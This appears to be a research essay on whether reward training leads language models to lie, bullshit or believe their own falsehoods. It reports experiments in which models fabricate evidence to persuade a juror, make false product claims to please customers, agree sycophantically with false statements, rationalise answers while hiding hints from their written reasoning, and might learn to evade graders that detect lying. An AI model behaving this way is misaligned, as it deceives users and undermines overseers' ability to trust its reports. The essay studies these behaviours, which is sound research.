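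*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applied Trivers's theory to such systems. It argued that an AI might believe its own illusions, report its beliefs accurately and still mislead people, so making it honest would not be enough.

But changed belief is only one possible result of rewarding false answers. The chatbot might still represent the room as noisy while saying it is quiet, which would be knowing falsehood. Its answers might stop depending on what it represents about the room, which would be indifference to truth, like that of the sentry who calls "all's well" without looking. Or it might come to represent the room as quiet. All three could earn the same score, so the evolutionary argument needs a reason why training would favour the last.

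### Whether false answers score well

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained two small models from Alibaba to act as prosecutors in historical cases from London's Old Bailey. Another model played a juror and stated the probability that it would convict. The researchers rewarded the prosecutors almost entirely for how much that probability rose over three exchanges. They instructed the prosecutors to be honest, but the juror could not see the evidence.

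After 100 training steps, the smaller model raised a sceptical juror's probability by 0.86 on average, up from 0.49 before training. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, though they had not trained on those tasks.

Fabrication and misrepresentation were among the tactics most strongly associated with convincing the juror, but logical argument was also associated with success. A model could therefore earn the reward without lying. Wei and colleagues suggest that training favours whichever effective tactics are easiest for a model to discover.

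A simulated juror may be easier to fool than a person. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports a much smaller effect in political conversations. Using a reward model for persuasiveness made chatbots 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and reduced the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 points.

Not every false answer that pleases people comes from reward. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives up a correct answer to agree with a user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces much of the problem to human feedback that favours agreement over correctness. But Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of models from different stages of training and found two separate behaviours. Models already shifted towards answers suggested in the prompt before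 they were trained as assistants, and they shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable person. The tendency to drop their own answer when a user objected appeared mainly after assistant training. Some of that training used example answers rather than rewards, so even the second behaviour may not come from reward alone.

A developer can change the reward once somebody notices that it is producing lies, whereas natural selection has no designer who can change what counts as success.

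### Whether graders catch false answers

People usually discover lies through outside evidence, often days later. A grader who scores an answer immediately can't take such evidence into account.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained to satisfy customers of a simulated online shop. The model had information about three products, while the customer saw only their prices. When the model had no information on whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, Meta's Llama 3 claimed that it did 21% of the time before this training and 85% afterwards. When the information showed that the product lacked the feature, false claims that it had the feature rose from 12% to 68%. Customer satisfaction also rose, with more than 80% of responses receiving the top rating.

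If graders never catch lies, false answers have an advantage, but the model has no reason to believe them. The evolutionary argument applies only if graders catch enough lies to hurt the model's score, but not so many that honesty always scores better.

In another experiment, Wei and colleagues had a model compare the prosecutor's claims with the evidence. They subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misleading or coercive tactic it found. After 200 steps, use of these tactics had fallen by more than half, but the prosecutor had become only about a quarter more persuasive than before training. Coercion fell more than fabrication and other distortions did. One reason may be that the penalty applied only once for each kind of tactic, so six fabricated claims reduced the reward no more than one did. If fabrication raised the juror's probability by 0.4, it would still increase the reward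 overall.

### Whether knowing the truth gives a model away

A person's voice may rise when they lie, but graders usually see only a model's final text. A model that represents the room as noisy and one that represents it as quiet can both write "The room is quiet."

Longer answers might contain clues, such as the differences in wording that a simple classifier detected in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiment, but nobody tested whether graders noticed them.

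Suppose guests catch 30% of the falsehoods the chatbot knows are false but only 20% of those it believes. If it gets 8 points when a falsehood goes uncaught and none otherwise, it averages 5.6 points for a falsehood it knows is false and 6.4 for one it believes. Coming to believe the falsehood would then raise its total score if this lowered its score on other tasks by less than 0.8 points. If guests caught both kinds equally often, the chatbot would gain nothing by believing it. People may also forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie, but a score based only on the text can't reflect that difference.

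Knowledge of the truth can still affect what a model says. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied twelve models and found that many of the same internal components respond to a false statement whether the model is asked to judge the statement by itself or a user asserts it. Switching off these components in Google's Gemma 2 raised its agreement with users' false claims from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging separate statements hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. The components seem to restrain agreement without being necessary for telling true statements from false ones.

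Training could therefore make a model more agreeable by weakening this signal's effect on its answers, without changing its judgement of the facts. Pandey's comparison of two related models is consistent with this. The one that had received further training on preferred answers was 3.6 times as sycophantic as the other, but the components involved were much the same. This suggests that a model can become more agreeable without forming a new belief, though it doesn't show that the model represented every fact as accurately as before.

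The comparison with people has a serious weakness. Trivers's theory assumes that liars can't easily hide the signs of lying unless they believe the lie. But training can change the connection between what a model represents and what it writes, so a model might learn to write a convincing falsehood without representing it as true. This makes Pinker's objection that evolution could change a decision rule instead of a belief stronger for models than for people.

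### What reward does to written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so graders can also check the reasoning for signs of lying. *AI Deception* (2023) suggested that this reasoning may resemble human self-deception when it hides the real influences on an answer.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, rewarded Llama 3 for a particular kind of answer, such as recommending an immediate payoff over a larger one later. They then gave it written principles that called for the opposite. As training went on, the model followed the principles less often and produced more justifications for breaking them. In one response, it justified passing up the later payoff with "I may not even need it in a year". The same happened when the researchers reversed the reward and the principles, and when they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests.

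In four of the five tasks, the reward depended only on the recommendation and the format, so nothing directly rewarded biased reasoning. Another model rated how biased the reasoning was on a five-point scale. In a check of 50 responses, one researcher's ratings were within a point of that model's on 46. However, in the main version of these four tasks, the researchers asked the model being trained for its own answer before it considered the principles, which may have encouraged it to defend that answer. When they simply told it to follow the principles, it complied more often, but its compliance still usually declined with training.

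These justifications resemble those of a caterer who has already decided to blame his supplier, but they are weak evidence about belief because they mostly concern which option to choose rather than whether a fact is true. Howe and Carroll also point out that biased reasoning may accurately record how the model reached its answer, or may equally be a plausible story that had little effect on the answer.

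A model's internal activity can give some indication of what it will answer before it writes any reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a supposed expert's opinion. They focused on cases where the written reasoning did not mention the hint. A classifier predicted whether the model would switch to the hinted answer, using only activity from before the reasoning began. Given one case where the model switched and one where it did not, the classifier would pick out the switch 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

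The researchers also tested whether they could identify the hinted option itself from the activity. For one model and set of questions, accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and 95% near the end. High accuracy does not mean that the model favoured the hinted option. The hint was in its context throughout, and in two of the models the researchers could usually identify the hinted option at the end even when the model had rejected it. So the model may not have set the hint aside and then returned to it, as the change in accuracy suggests.

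The prediction of switching is better evidence of an early preference, though the classifier may partly have detected which questions the model was unsure about. These models also weren't trained to follow the hints. Applying the same method to Howe and Carroll's models would show whether reward training determines a model's answer before it starts reasoning.

### Whether reward changes belief

Liang and colleagues tried to measure whether training for customers' approval changed what a model believed or only what it claimed. They asked it a separate multiple-choice question about each product and treated the probability it gave to an answer as its belief. They then calculated an index of indifference to truth:

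1 − |*r*|

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. The index is near 0 when the claims closely follow the beliefs and 1 when they are unrelated to them.

Training raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The trained model often asserted things to which it gave a low probability when answering multiple-choice questions. Liang and colleagues concluded that it had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

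This is good evidence that the model did not come to believe everything it told customers. But the index can't reliably distinguish indifference from lying. The researchers count as lying a strong negative correlation, which would mean saying yes when the truth is no and no when it is yes. A dishonest horse dealer calls nearly all his horses sound, including the lame ones, so his claims correlate only weakly with what he knows, and the index would count him as indifferent.

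A better sign that a model is knowingly saying something false is whether the truth still influences how it misleads people. In one example, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen. The assistant's information listed one of three televisions as LED and did not give the screen type of the other two. After training, Llama 2 suggested that those two might offer the deep blacks typical of OLED but warned that the LED one might not be suitable, so it was still using the information it had been given. Training also increased the use of true but misleading statements, which often work by leaving out the damaging fact. It is hard to leave out a fact without taking it into account, though a model could also learn a general habit of mentioning only good points.

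The separate question is also an imperfect measure of belief. Shkolnikov argues that a model's answer to a simpler question may not show what it believed when it made its original claim.

The Old Bailey experiment comes closest to showing that the model's beliefs changed. Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from before, during and after training. They showed each version of the model the evidence and asked whether the claims were true. Later versions wrongly accepted more of the same claims, even though their own fabrications were easier to recognise. All versions did worse when asked mid-trial, while still acting as prosecutor.

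The researchers concluded that some fabrications were mistakes rather than deliberate deception. That is plausible, but the test used only false claims, so a model that had learned to say "true" more often would make more errors even if its assessment of each case had not changed. Including real evidence would have revealed such a habit, and a truth probe could have tested whether the model's internal representation had changed too.

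The models' failure to recognise fabrications was probably not the main reason they produced them. Wei and colleagues added training that made the models almost perfect at spotting fabricated claims, but the models still used about as many misleading and coercive tactics as before. Researchers could use these models to test the evolutionary argument more directly, by checking whether jurors find a fabrication less convincing when it comes from a model that can recognise it.

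*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes self-deception in models that competed for contracts and revised their own written strategies. When the models were free to choose how to improve, they later acknowledged all the deception that an auditing model had found. After the researchers encouraged them to mislead, Gemini acknowledged 67% of it and Qwen 70%. But the models' parameters never changed. A model following a deceptive strategy might also lie about having deceived anyone, so it is hard to tell from these rates whether the models believed their own claims or were still lying.

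### The cost of a changed belief

A false belief can kill an animal even when no one is watching, but training penalizes a model's false belief only if a grader scores a task that depends on it. Suppose the hotel's chatbot comes to represent the room above the bar as quiet and recommends it to a light sleeper. The mistake will lower the chatbot's score if guests rate the conversation after a night in the room, but not if they rate it before they go upstairs.

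Developers of general-purpose assistants usually reward accuracy on many tasks, so a model with a false belief that affects several of them could lose a lot of reward. None of these studies measured that loss. Pandey's experiment suggests that a model can lose less by saying things it knows are false, since Gemma agreed with false claims almost three times as often without becoming less accurate on separate statements. If a falsehood is equally convincing whether or not the model believes it, the reward does little to favor a change in the model's belief.

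Training might still change the model's beliefs as a by-product. Rewarding a convincing false answer makes the model more likely to produce those words again, and the parameters that produce them may also affect how the model judges the claim. This could be why the prosecutors became worse at recognising fabrications, even if believing the fabrications did not make the prosecutors more convincing.

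To separate these explanations, researchers could train copies of a model with graders who are equally good at checking facts but differ in how well they detect signs of lying. If beliefs changed more in the copies whose graders were better at detecting lies, that would support the evolutionary argument. However, a model trained against such graders may learn to evade detection without becoming honest or coming to believe its false answers.
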